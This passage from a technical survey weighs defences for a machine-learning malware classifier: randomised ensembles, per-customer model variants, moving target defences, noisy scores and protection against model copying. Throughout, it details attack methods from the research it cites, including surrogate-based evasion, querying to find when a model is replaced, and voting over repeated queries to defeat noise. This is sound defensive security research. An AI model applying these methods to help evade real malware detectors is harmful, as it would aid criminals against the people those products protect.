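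Their own attack, ARC, works on one model at a time:

1. It takes the model that the ensemble uses most often and finds the shortest way across its decision boundary.
2. It moves the input far enough in that direction to fool the model, and scales the change to fit the budget.
3. It calculates how often the whole ensemble would now be right, and keeps the change unless this accuracy has risen.
4. It goes on to the next model, starting from the change it has kept so far.

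Against A and B, ARC first adds 1.2 units of game text, which lowers the ensemble's accuracy to 50%. It then tries to fool B as well, but any permitted change that fools B no longer fools A, so the accuracy stays at 50%, which is the correct answer. A neural network's boundary is curved, so ARC treats it as straight near the current input, takes a small step and repeats.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear models with two classes, ARC always finds a harmful change if one exists and every model classifies the original input correctly. It may not find the most harmful one.

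They trained ensembles with BAT on four image collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The perturbation budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other three.

| Images | Single adversarially trained model | BAT ensemble under averaged PGD | BAT ensemble under ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
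| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

On CIFAR-10, the apparent gain of 15 points became a loss of 5. The figures for the single model come from ordinary PGD, but using ARC throughout leads to the same conclusion. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied how often the ensemble used its first model, robust accuracy under ARC was highest when it always used that model, with no randomisation.

They also tested three models trained with DVERGE, a method that gives models different weaknesses. Each model withstood about 87% of the examples made for the others. But drawing one of the three at random gave a robust accuracy of only 14.88% under ARC, compared with 43.36% under averaged PGD. Testing each model on examples made for the others is therefore a poor measure of how well the set resists an attacker who targets several models at once.

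### When a mixture beats its best member

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023), the same two researchers worked out exactly when drawing between two models helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the models' error rates under attack, and let π be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either model but can't fool both with the same change. A random choice beats the better model if and only if

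π > |η₁ − η₂|.

When this holds, the best probabilities are always 50:50, and the error rate is (η₁ + η₂ − π)/2. For example, with error rates of 50% and 56% and π = 20%, the ensemble's error rate is 43%. If the weaker model's error rate were 75%, the difference of 25 points would exceed π, so the company should use the stronger model alone.

This explains why BAT failed. Its second model never withstood an attack, so η₂ was 100%, while η₁ was about 54% on CIFAR-10, a difference of 46 points. Since π can't exceed η₁, meeting the condition would require that at least 84% of the inputs on which an attacker could fool the first model were ones where no single change fooled both. The lopsided probabilities were also a warning sign, because PGD tests had suggested using the first model about 90% of the time, but the theorem rules out a unique optimum anywhere except at 50:50 or with one model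 alone.

With more models, a randomised ensemble is never worse than its worst member. At best, when no change to an input fools more than one model, an ensemble of *k* equally robust models has 1/*k* of the error rate of a single member.

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design BARRE, a training method meant to keep every model robust. The first model gets ordinary adversarial training. Each later model starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on images altered to fool the whole ensemble, including the new model. The method also recalculates how often to use each model. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC for BARRE and for an ensemble of models that the researchers adversarially trained separately.

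| Network | One model | Separately trained ensemble | BARRE ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five models | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, five models | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, four models | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

A randomised ensemble can beat a single model of the same size when tested with a suitable attack. Most of the gain came from having several robust models, and BARRE's special training added at most 1.6 percentage points. All the gains were far below the theoretical limit. Four models, each with the first ResNet-18's error rate of 51%, could in principle reach a robust accuracy of 87%.

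The main benefit was less computation. MRBoost, a method that runs all the models and averages their answers, reached 52.15% with four ResNet-18 networks. BARRE came within 0.02 points of that with a quarter of the computation, since it runs only one model per image. But the company would still have to train and store all four. The single ResNet-18 on RobustBench did about as well, at 52.48%, though under a different attack.

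Saving computation matters little for a malware classifier. A network the size of Cylance's takes about two million multiplications per file, which is far less work than extracting the file's features. The company could run four such networks on every file and combine their verdicts.

### A fixed rule that does at least as well

For a classifier with two classes, some fixed way of combining the models always does at least as well as choosing among them at random. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues proved this in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023) for an attacker who knows the models but can't predict which one will be drawn. To follow the proof, suppose models A and B each wrongly flag 0.01% of benign files, never the same ones, and the attacker alters only malware.

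| Rule | Altered malware that gets through | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Draw A or B at random | 50% | 0.01% |
| Flag a file if either model flags it | 0% | 0.02% |
| Flag a file only if both models flag it | 100% | 0% |

The figures for the random draw are the averages of the figures for the two fixed rules, as they would be for any two models drawn with equal probability. An average can't be better than both of the numbers that go into it, so at least one fixed rule does at least as well as the random draw, however the company weighs missed malware against false alarms. With more models, the fixed rules are weighted votes with different thresholds, and the same argument applies.

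The theorem concerns total error, so a company with a strict limit on false alarms needs to be more careful. If the limit is 0.01%, the random draw stays within it but the "either" rule exceeds it. To use the "either" rule, the company would have to raise both models' thresholds until each wrongly flags only 0.005% of benign files, then check how much altered malware the rule still catches.

This is consistent with the result of Pinot and colleagues, who start with a fixed classifier and find a better mixture. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues start with a mixture and find a fixed rule that is at least as good, but that rule may be more complicated than any classifier in the mixture. In one of the 2023 paper's examples, no straight decision boundary has an error rate below one third under attack, but choosing at random between two straight boundaries reduces the error rate to one quarter. A fixed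 rule can match that by combining the two lines into a boundary with a corner.

With three or more classes, choosing a classifier at random can give higher accuracy under attack than any fixed classifier. For example, an attacker might be able to alter any two of three images, each from a different class, into the same picture, but be unable to turn all three into the same one. This gives three shared pictures, one for each pair. An image is protected only if both of its shared pictures receive its label. A fixed classifier gives each shared picture one label, so it can protect at most one of the three images. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right half the time on all three images, so its accuracy under attack is 50% instead of 33%.

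*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several datasets in which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error, and identifies three conditions the data must satisfy for this to happen. The data for a model that sorts malware into families might meet them, but a model that only chooses between "malicious" and "benign" can't benefit in this way.

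A company can make a randomised defence deterministic by drawing the random choices once, in advance, and taking a majority vote over the resulting predictions. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, proved that with enough draws the vote is almost always right on any input where the random version is right clearly more than half the time under every permitted change. The number of draws in the theorem is impractically large, at about 184,000 for a million possible changes, a margin of ten percentage points and a 1% risk of failure.

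Ahmadi and colleagues found that 11 fixed models were enough to match a random defence. They tested a method by Dong and Xu that fills part of a network's first layer with random numbers and draws new ones for each image. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a vote over 11 models with fixed random numbers had 66.96% robust accuracy, compared with 65.91% for a vote over 30 fresh draws. The 11 models had trained with their own fixed numbers, which may account for the difference. Both figures are probably too high, because plain PGD lowered the fixed version's accuracy to 63.02%, and AutoAttack, which includes improved versions of PGD, should have lowered it further.

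### Attackers who try again

So far, the attacker has had one attempt per file. Against a random defence, each further attempt is a new draw. If each answer is right with independent probability *p*, the chance of at least one wrong answer in *N* attempts is

1 − *p*<sup>*N*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.9, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. With the 50:50 draw between models A and B, that chance is 99.9%. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time, so repeating a failed attempt against it doesn't help.

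In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They measured it on randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. The version that used the same noise for every query kept a constant accuracy as the number of attempts grew, while the accuracy of the random version fell below it, even with the 100 noisy copies the method's designers had used.

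They then tested whether randomness at least helps against a single strong attack. The two versions of randomised smoothing were about equally robust once the vote included five noisy copies. The results were also nearly identical for a defence that adds noise to an image and then refines it with an energy-based model, which scores how likely an image is.

The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The researchers varied the number of random seeds, the starting values that determine the noise:

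| Noise used by DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| New random noise for every query | 88% |
| Two fixed noise patterns in alternation | 83% |
| One fixed noise pattern | 67% |

Lucas and colleagues point out that the fully fixed version kept 76% of the original's robust accuracy, and conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise. The remaining 21-point difference is still large. But rotating through three patterns was enough to reach the full 88%, and three known patterns add little unpredictability. An attacker could look for a change that works against all three, so part of the difference may arise because the attack worked poorly against changing noise.

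Repeated attempts could also erase the random version's advantage. If every image had the same 12% chance of being misclassified on each attempt, the random version's accuracy would fall from 88% to 60% after four attempts, below the fixed version's 67%. If it always failed on the same 12% of images, repeated attempts would not help the attacker. Anyone who tests a random defence should therefore report how often the attack succeeds on each input, as well as the average.

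The malware company can remove most of this weakness by making the draw depend on the file. It could hash the file's features together with a secret key and use the result to pick the model, so that the same file always gets the same model. An attacker could still get a new draw by changing a feature slightly, but each variant would require another query. The method works only on the company's own servers, because a criminal who has the product could find the key in it.

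Randomness also makes a defence harder to test. With a fixed defence, Lucas and colleagues could check every point of a grid in a small slice of the space around an image. On k-Winners-Take-All, a defence already known to mask gradients, this grid search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single run of PGD found only 63%. On an undefended model, the figures were 98% and 92%. The researchers advise designers to avoid randomness where possible, and otherwise to test a fixed version of the defence as well.

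### Noise against query attacks

The best remaining argument for randomness is that it hinders attackers who see only the model's answers. A query attack changes a file a little, checks whether the score has fallen, and keeps the change if it has. Random noise makes this comparison unreliable.

Suppose a small change lowers a file's score by 0.01, and the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. The noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the attacker would judge the change correctly only 56% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the attacker would have to average about 136 scores for each version of the file. An attack with 500 such comparisons would need about 136,000 queries instead of 1,000. At 1,000 queries a day per account, that takes 136 days with one account, or less than a day and a half with 100. The real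 increase may be smaller, because many query attacks can recover from a few wrong steps.

The noise affects honest customers less than attackers. Most of the customers' files score well above or below the threshold, where this much noise won't change the verdict. A query attack often works close to the threshold, where noise is most likely to change the verdict.

Even Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against this kind of attacker, and they cite a 2019 benchmark by Dong and colleagues as evidence. In more recent tests of Caliber, attackers could average the noise away by repeating their queries, unless the service always used the same noise for the same input.

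Choosing at random among a few models is a poor source of noise. If the service has two models and returns exact scores, an attacker who submits the same file several times will see only two different scores. For later versions of the file, the attacker can often tell which model answered and compare scores from the same model. Noise that varies continuously is harder to filter out.

Noise doesn't stop a criminal who can compute exact scores offline, and mild noise does little against an outsider who trains a surrogate, as the Caliber tests showed.

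The company also has to decide whether noise may change the verdict. If it may, noise slows down attacks that use only labels, but a malicious file near the threshold will sometimes pass, and the attacker can keep submitting it until it does. If the company adds noise only to the displayed score and computes the verdict without it, resubmitting a file doesn't help the attacker, but label-only attacks are not slowed. Returning no score has the same effect on attackers and is simpler, so noisy scores are worth considering only if customers need to see a score.

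## Giving installations different models and changing them over time

Choosing a model at random for each query does little to stop a criminal who buys the product, because the installed copy has to contain every model it might choose. The company can instead give different customers different models. Each installation runs one fixed model, and however long the criminal studies their own copy, they won't know whether the results apply to anyone else's.

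### Testing once against every customer

At the Black Hat security conference in 2015, Klein and Peters, data scientists at the security company BluVector, argued in *Defeating Machine Learning* that installations should run different models. Antivirus companies traditionally sent the same signatures to all their customers. They pointed out that machine learning products repeat this weakness when every customer runs the same model. An attacker who buys one licence can keep changing a malicious program's disguise in private until it evades detection, because the model stays the same between attempts.

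Klein and Peters assumed an attacker who has a copy of the software but can't reverse engineer it, so this attack takes much less skill than Skylight Cyber's analysis of Cylance. In an ordinary test, their classifier missed 3.8% of malicious Windows programs. If each newly disguised version of a program had an independent 3.8% chance of getting past the classifier, the attacker would need about 26 attempts on average, which a script could make in minutes.

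### Retraining with the customer's own files

The company could train each customer's model on a different random selection of its files, but that adds no new information. The product could also treat its own verdicts on local files as labels, but that only reinforces what the model has already learned. Klein and Peters preferred to retrain each model with the customer's false alarms, after an analyst had corrected their labels.

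They started with a model trained on 20,000 benign and 20,000 malicious files, then added harmless local files that this model had wrongly flagged:

| Local files added | False alarms on local files | False alarms on the company's test files | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| 200 | 14.4% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 400 | 8.3% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 2,000 | 3.8% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
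| 4,000 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 3.4% |

The customer benefits even if nobody attacks, because the retrained model stops flagging most of the local files that caused trouble.

Klein and Peters then trained ten models, each with a different random set of 1,000 local files. The models were about equally accurate on average, but any two shared only 46% of their errors, give or take 3 points. This percentage seems to be the number of errors both models make divided by the number at least one of them makes. If so, two models with equally many errors each repeat about 63% of the other's (2 × 0.46 / 1.46), so the models are more alike than the 46% figure makes them look.

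The figure also covers only natural errors, meaning mistakes on files that nobody has altered to fool the models, and it counts false alarms and missed malware together. An attacker can search for a weakness that many models share. Two models might classify many unusual installers differently, yet both classify a file as safe if it contains enough text from a popular game. An attack that added this text would fool both almost every time, even if their natural errors overlapped by only 46%.

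Klein and Peters repeated their demonstration with four retrained models to show that these could stop malware that had evaded the original. Their slides give no success rates, and the attacker in the demonstration prepared the malware against the original model only. A better-informed attacker could retrain several copies of the model on their own files and release only malware that evaded all of them.

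### The model as a secret key

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. By the same principle, the anti-malware company should assume that attackers know how it produces its varied models but not which one a particular customer runs. The protection then depends on how many distinct models exist, how quickly the company can replace them and whether attackers can tell from a model's answers which one it is.

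Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, built a classifier around such a key. They randomly divided the classes into two groups many times, and for each division trained a model to tell the two groups apart. Each class has its own pattern of group memberships, and the system picks the class whose pattern best fits the models' predictions, or abstains if none fits well. The attacker knows the training data and the method but not the divisions.

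This works better with many classes. Suppose an attacker wants to turn an image of one class into another, and a model puts these two classes in different groups. With ten classes, the other eight can fall into the two groups in 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways. A malware classifier with only "malicious" and "benign" has no other classes, so there is no grouping to keep secret. The company would first have to sort files into many families of malware and harmless software. The proof by Shi and colleagues is also limited to attackers who choose all queries in advance, so it does not cover query attacks.

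A large number of keys doesn't guarantee much either. In *HybridMTD*, Tahayori, Saad and colleagues let four models, chosen at random from ten, vote on each input, which gives 210 possible combinations. But if a malware author finds a change that fools seven of the ten, and ties are decided at random, that change will get past the vote about 82% of the time. In the paper's tests, the attacker with full knowledge of the models targeted only four of them, so the tests don't show how the defence would fare against someone who targeted all ten.

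The comparison with cryptography fails here because an attack developed on a model almost the same as the target often works on the target too, whereas a key that is almost right usually decrypts nothing.

### Making thousands of copies

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a situation very close to the malware company's. One buyer can test attacks on their own copy as often as they like, then gets one or a few chances to use the result on another buyer's copy. In the paper's example, a driver tests an alteration to a road sign on their own self-driving car and then alters the sign.

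The simplest way to vary the copies is to train each one separately with different random settings. In one paper's experiments, each copy took 3,800 seconds to train, so training copies for a million customers would take about 120 years of processor time. A malware classifier the size of Cylance's would probably train faster, but the company would still have to store and test every copy.

Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for ways to turn one trained model into many. In their best method, the seller adds a second set of class scores to the model's own. For buyer *i*, the output is

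*M*(*x*) + *R*<sub>i</sub>(*x*),

rescaled so that the scores add up to one. *M* is the original model, and *R*<sub>i</sub> measures how well the image fits secret patterns generated from that buyer's random seed. An attack on one copy mostly works by changing the fit with that copy's patterns, which has little effect on a copy with different ones. Each copy needs only 2 kilobytes of extra storage, compared with 78 megabytes for a separately trained model, and takes 0.4 milliseconds longer per image.

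The table shows how often an adversarial example that fooled one copy also fooled another. Each range covers three attacks that use only the model's output labels.

| How the seller made the copies | Objects (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5–27.0% | 5.4–7.8% |
| Secret patterns | 2.5–9.2% | 0.5–8.4% |
| Separate training and secret patterns | 2.5–5.3% | 0.1–2.3% |
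| Mixing the scores of different classes | 20.5–34.0% | 7.9–19.8% |

The secret patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.8 points for objects and 0.5 points for traffic signs.

Mixing class scores takes almost no computation, but it can't help a malware classifier with only two classes. The method adds a fraction α of one class's score to another's, according to a secret permutation. Ten classes allow about 3.6 million permutations, but two classes allow only two. One changes nothing, and the other turns scores *m* and *b* into *m* + α*b* and *b* + α*m*. For any α below 1, the larger score stays larger, so the verdict doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding dummy classes when a model has few real ones.

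The secret patterns may also be weaker than the table suggests. They misdirect the attacker's search but leave the original model's weaknesses in place, much as gradient masking does. On CIFAR-10, one of the three attacks fooled the attacker's own copy only 59.1% of the time, but another did so 97.5% of the time, so the patterns seem to hinder some search methods more than others. An attacker can also buy several copies and attack their average, in which the different patterns partly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues found that the success of this attack against other buyers' copies rose gradually with the number of copies averaged.

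A bigger problem for malware is that these attacks look for the smallest change that works. A file that barely crosses one model's decision boundary can easily fall short of another's, but a sensible malware author would keep changing the file past that point. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, tested both kinds of attack on three separately trained models, all hardened by adversarial training. When the attack stopped as soon as it had fooled one model, the others classified 74.1% of the images correctly. When it continued until that model was wrong with high confidence, the others classified only 8.3% correctly.

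### Models trained not to share weaknesses

Abdelnabi and Fritz trained models together so that an attack on one would do little to the rest, and called them adversarially disjoint. For every pair of models *i* and *j*, their training adds the penalty

max( *L*<sub>i</sub>(*x* + ε∇*L*<sub>j</sub>) − *L*<sub>i</sub>(*x*), 0 ),

where *L*<sub>i</sub> is the loss of model *i* and ∇*L*<sub>j</sub> is the gradient an attacker would follow to fool model *j*. The penalty is zero if following that gradient doesn't raise model *i*'s loss. Early in training, the method also pushes the models' gradients to point in different directions. That alone was not enough. With three models, accuracy on images altered to fool another model was 21% with only different gradient directions, 85.9% with only the transfer penalties and 96.2% with both.

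The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of about 8/255. The last column averages over all pairings of the attacker's model and the victim's, including those where the two are the same.

| Set of models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy when the victim has a different model | Average over all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with ordinary adversarial training | 85.2% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
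| 3 disjoint | 94.1% | 95.8% | 63.9% |
| 5 disjoint | 93.7% | 93.8% | 75.1% |
| 8 disjoint | 93.5% | 89.9% | 78.7% |

The disjoint models were also fairly robust to the attack designed to cause confident mistakes. In the set of eight, accuracy averaged 79.1% when the victim had a different model, though it varied a lot between pairs.

A customer with the same model as the attacker gets no protection, since each disjoint model misclassifies almost every image altered to fool it. If the results carried over to malware, an attacker with one of eight models would get past about 21% of installations instead of all of them. That could stop an attacker from breaking into a particular company, but a criminal who sends ransomware to a million customers would still get past the classifier on about 213,000 devices.

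An attacker who has several of the models can fool all of them at once. Using all four models in one set, Abdelnabi and Fritz reduced the accuracy of each to 0.1% or less. If the company assigned eight models at random, an attacker would have to buy about 22 licences on average to get all eight, which is a small expense for a ransomware group. The company could make this harder by giving the same model to all licences that share a payment card or company address.

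Producing more models is difficult. Training five at once with every pairwise penalty lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 91.3%. Abdelnabi and Fritz raised it to 93.7% by applying the penalties to only three randomly chosen models at a time. Adding a fifth model to four finished ones gave only 90.5%, so the company might have to retrain the whole set whenever it wanted a new model. It would also have to adapt the penalties to changes that leave a program working. A malware author could still combine the changes that fool different models, as in the earlier example with game text and office text.

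### Four systems that change their models

A moving target defence changes over time which model answers, or how it answers. The random memory addresses in operating systems are an older use of the idea. Four systems apply it to classifiers:

| System | Who answers a query | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| MTDeep | One of several neural networks | A new draw for each query |
| DeepMTD | A set of slightly different copies of one network, which vote | The system makes new copies when it is idle |
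| Morphence | The most confident model in a pool | The system replaces the pool after a fixed number of queries |
| StratDef | One of several models of different types | A new draw for each query |

MTDeep works out how often to use each network by modelling a game in which the defender commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker responds. StratDef also calculates a strategy, but it chooses models that share few weaknesses. DeepMTD treats an input as an attack if too few of its copies agree.

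To build its pool of models, *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) adds random noise to the weights of a trained model, retrains each noisy copy on differently transformed data to restore its accuracy, and gives some of the copies adversarial training. Amich and Eshete accept that an attacker who guesses the size of the pool could work out which model answers which query, so Morphence replaces the whole pool.

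How often it can do so depends on how fast the company can train. Let *T*<sub>n</sub> be the time needed to train a new pool, *T*<sub>q</sub> the time per query and *K* the number of pools in reserve. The system must not run out of pools, so each one has to serve at least

*Q* = *T*<sub>n</sub> / (*K* · *T*<sub>q</sub>)

queries. If training takes an hour and the service handles a million files a day, *T*<sub>q</sub> is about 0.086 seconds. With five pools in reserve, each must last for about 8,300 queries. Once the reserve has shrunk to one pool, each must last for about 42,000, or an hour of traffic. An attacker can send a few hundred queries in much less time than that.

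Amich and Eshete reported that Morphence was more robust than a single adversarially trained model on two image collections. But in the two attacks they describe as white-box, the attacker had full access to the original model but not to the noisy copies that answered the queries. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker should at least know how to make similar copies, and could then have designed an attack against many such copies at once.

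### The same systems under attack

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such tested all four systems on malware. They used two collections of Android apps, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. The attackers in their tests didn't know they faced a moving target defence.

One attacker sent files to the system, recorded its verdicts and used them to train four surrogates: a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. The attacker altered malware to fool one surrogate and tried it on the real system only if it fooled at least three of the four. The attacker assumed that a change that fooled such different models would probably fool whichever one the defender was using. The highest evasion rates were 96.3% on DREBIN and 96.1% on AndroZoo, which contain Android apps,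 and 42.3% on SLEIPNIR, which contains Windows programs. With other numbers of training files, the SLEIPNIR rate reached 53%. Attackers could only add features to the Windows programs but could also remove some from the Android apps, which probably explains most of the difference.

These rates exclude malware that never fooled the surrogates, so they overstate the share of all malware that would get through. Rashid and Such also altered lists of features rather than the programs themselves. They reversed changes that would clearly have broken a program, but did not build and run the altered malware.

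Another attacker used no surrogate model and copied features from harmless programs into the malware until the detector classified it as harmless. This attacker evaded most of the defences after an average of fewer than 100 queries on the Android collections and fewer than 150 on the Windows one.

This is partly because some of the systems hardly changed. MTDeep's calculation always selected a single network, so the system behaved like an ordinary classifier. DeepMTD made new copies only when idle, and its answers rarely changed. An altered sample that got past MTDeep, DeepMTD or Morphence once did so in all 100 repeated attempts. StratDef's answers did vary. In the surrogate attack, successful samples got past it again 95% of the time on DREBIN, 53% on SLEIPNIR and 65% on AndroZoo.

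Morphence's schedule for replacing its models was easy to discover. Rashid and Such submitted the same sample 10,000 times and found that the verdict differed between 3,000 and 5,000 queries, and again between 7,000 and 8,000. They concluded that the system replaced its models every 1,000 queries or sooner. Someone who knows this can complete an attack before the next change. Rashid and Such recommend changing models based on time or at random, so that users can't trigger the change.

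StratDef and Morphence did better than the other two overall. The surrogate attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against StratDef on AndroZoo and about 1% against Morphence on SLEIPNIR. Attackers who could send enough queries still beat both in some tests. StratDef's good results deserve some caution because Rashid and Such designed it themselves.

They also tested a fixed rule that uses the same models as StratDef and flags a file if any of them does. On DREBIN, the query attack succeeded about 20% of the time against both StratDef and the fixed rule. On SLEIPNIR, the fixed rule stopped every attempt that used surrogates trained on its verdicts. It also had one of the highest false positive rates in the study. This is roughly what one would expect from the theorem about fixed rules. DeepMTD did worse with 20 models than Morphence did with four, so adding more models was not enough by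 itself.

*Toward Effective Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial AI* (Martin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a study for a military communications conference, was more negative. It combined a varied set of image models with random geometric changes to each input and random changes to the output. The combination was ineffective against a white-box attacker, who could completely bypass the random outputs by attacking a surrogate without randomness. The models were also too similar to one another. Martin and colleagues concluded that the combination's effectiveness against a black-box attacker depends entirely on whether attacks transfer between the models.

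A criminal who buys the malware-detection company's product has nearly white-box access to the model. Changing the model over time gives some protection only if an update arrives between the criminal's last test and the attack. With weekly updates and one day between testing and attacking, there is a one in seven chance of that, and even then the altered malware may get past the new model.

### Layers that customers share

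Commercial products often combine several detectors in layers. Microsoft described its Defender antivirus this way in 2018, with fast models on the device and larger ones in the cloud for files that the device can't classify. The company can change a cloud model within hours and without sending attackers a copy. All customers can share the same layers, so layering is different from giving installations different models.

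The two measures can work together. If the shipped models differ, malware that gets past one customer's device may be detected on another's, and the company can then block that file for everyone through the online service. This could help more than the direct protection from varying the models. At the 21% attack success rate from the disjoint models, most of the ransomware's first targets would report it.

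Klein and Peters said that the industry had not widely adopted varied models, citing logistics, cost and the risk vendors saw in them as reasons. They advised customers to ask their vendors about varied models. A buyer could ask whether two customers with the same product version always get the same score for the same file, and how quickly other sites are protected after an alarm at one.

### False alarms, support and updates

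Varied models make a product less predictable for honest users too. Among the ten models that Klein and Peters retrained, one wrongly flagged 1.6% of the company's harmless test files and missed 3.8% of the malware, while another wrongly flagged 3.5% and missed 2.2%. Customers paying the same price would therefore have had quite different products. The company can reduce these differences by adjusting each model's threshold, but it has to measure every model's false positive rate separately. At the low rates customers expect, that takes tens of thousands of harmless files per model. The company can extract the files' features once and reuse them for every model, which keeps the computation manageable.

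Support may cost more. Suppose the company has 1,000 models, each of which wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless programs, independently of the others. At least one model would then flag about 9.5% of harmless programs, or 950 out of 10,000 popular ones, compared with one program if every customer had the same model. The total number of false alarms would be about the same, but support staff would have to investigate hundreds of separate complaints and reproduce each with the right model. Software publishers could no longer check a new release by scanning it with one copy of the product. A shared list of known harmless programs would prevent many of these false alarms.

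Retraining at the customer's site means that customers don't have to share private data, which Klein and Peters count as an advantage, but the company would have to send them its training data. For 40,000 files with 7,000 features at four bytes each, that is about 1.1 gigabytes, and a criminal who bought the product would get the data too. The company also couldn't sign the retrained model in advance, so the product would have to accept models that the company never approved.

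Local retraining is also meant to stop the model from flagging certain files, which is what an attacker wants. If a hurried analyst marks a piece of malware as a false alarm, the next model may stop flagging similar malware. When a customer has only a few hundred corrected files, each mistake has a large effect on the retrained model.

The company can avoid most of these problems by training a small number of models itself, perhaps ten or twenty, and assigning one to each customer. It can test and sign every model, and support staff can keep a copy of each. When it discovers a successful attack, it should run the altered file through every model before deciding which to retrain, because customers who haven't reported the attack may not have noticed it.

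## Whether varied models are harder to copy

Varying the model could also make the malware classifier harder to copy. A surrogate is trained on the service's answers, and when these come from several models they contradict one another, so no single model fits them all.

The contradictions may not hinder the attacker much, though. Suppose model A flags programs that make more than 40 suspicious function calls, model B flags those that make more than 60, and the service picks one of the two at random for each query. If 10% of programs fall between the thresholds, a surrogate with a threshold of 50 will reproduce neither model but will still match the service's answers 95% of the time, because it agrees on all the programs outside that range and on half of those within it. A customer who submits the same programs to the service twice will also get matching answers 95% of the time.

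### Voting over repeated answers

If the service uses a cruder kind of variation and gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time, an attacker can submit each file several times and take the majority verdict.

| Times the attacker submits the file | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% |

Honest customers usually submit a file once, so one in five of the verdicts they get is wrong, and the defence hurts them more than it hurts the attacker.

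Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, proved a general version of this. Suppose an attack needs *q* queries against a service that always answers truthfully, and fails with probability δ. If the service instead gives the wrong label with probability at most ρ on every input, an attacker who votes over repeats needs at most

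8 / (1 − 2ρ)² · *q* · ln(*q*/δ)

queries, and fails with probability 2δ. For ρ = 20% the fraction is about 22, and the logarithm grows slowly. The proof assumes that the service draws new randomness for every query and is right more than half the time on every input.

Attackers can often succeed with far fewer queries than the formula gives. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a linear classifier with 64 features almost exactly, using 900 queries when it returned its predictions unaltered. When it gave the wrong label 40% of the time, they needed 36,546 queries with an algorithm designed for noisy answers. The formula gives about 2 million for δ = 1%. At Amazon's price at the time, the wrong labels raised the cost of the attack from $0.09 to $3.65, but they also made the service almost useless to everyone else.

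Neural networks take more effort to copy. Wang and colleagues also tested the noise defence Caliber on a service that returns only labels. They added enough noise to lower an image classifier's accuracy from about 64% to 47%. An attacker who submitted each image once got a surrogate with 44.9% accuracy, compared with 60.5% without the defence. Submitting each image 64 times and taking a vote on its label raised the surrogate's accuracy to 56.0%, but that takes 1.6 million queries for 25,000 images.

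### Giving the same wrong answer every time

The company can stop both the voting and the averaging of noisy scores by deriving each error from a secret hash of the file's features, so that the same features always produce the same error.

A surrogate can still learn from these answers because it trains on many files at once. Suppose 25 different malicious files have similar features. The service hashes each one separately, so at a 20% error rate it will label about 20 of them malicious and five benign. A surrogate that can't reproduce the secret hash will tend to give all 25 the same label, and the chance that most of the service's labels are wrong is only about 0.04%.

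If the attacker never submits a file twice, fixed errors are indistinguishable from fresh random ones, so any training method that tolerates random errors will tolerate these too. For linear classifiers, one standard method needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many answers, or 2.8 times as many at an error rate of ρ = 20%. The damage can be larger for a neural network with many classes, as in the image test above. But in that test, the surrogate lost about 16 points of accuracy with one query per image, while an honest user of the same service would have lost about 17.

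Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, cite theoretical work that calls extraction "inevitable" even when a service returns only labels and randomises them. They reason that a reasonably accurate model always leaks information about itself. A defence can still make copying harder, and several research teams have looked for kinds of variation that hinder attackers more than customers.

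### Random answers near the decision boundary

One approach confines the randomness to inputs that attackers need more than customers do. *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2014) proposed learning a distribution of linear classifiers instead of a single one. Training optimizes a mean μ and a covariance Σ so that any weights *w* drawn from the normal distribution *N*(μ, Σ) classify the training data accurately, while the draws differ from one another as much as possible. For each query, the service draws new weights and returns the sign of *w* · *x*.

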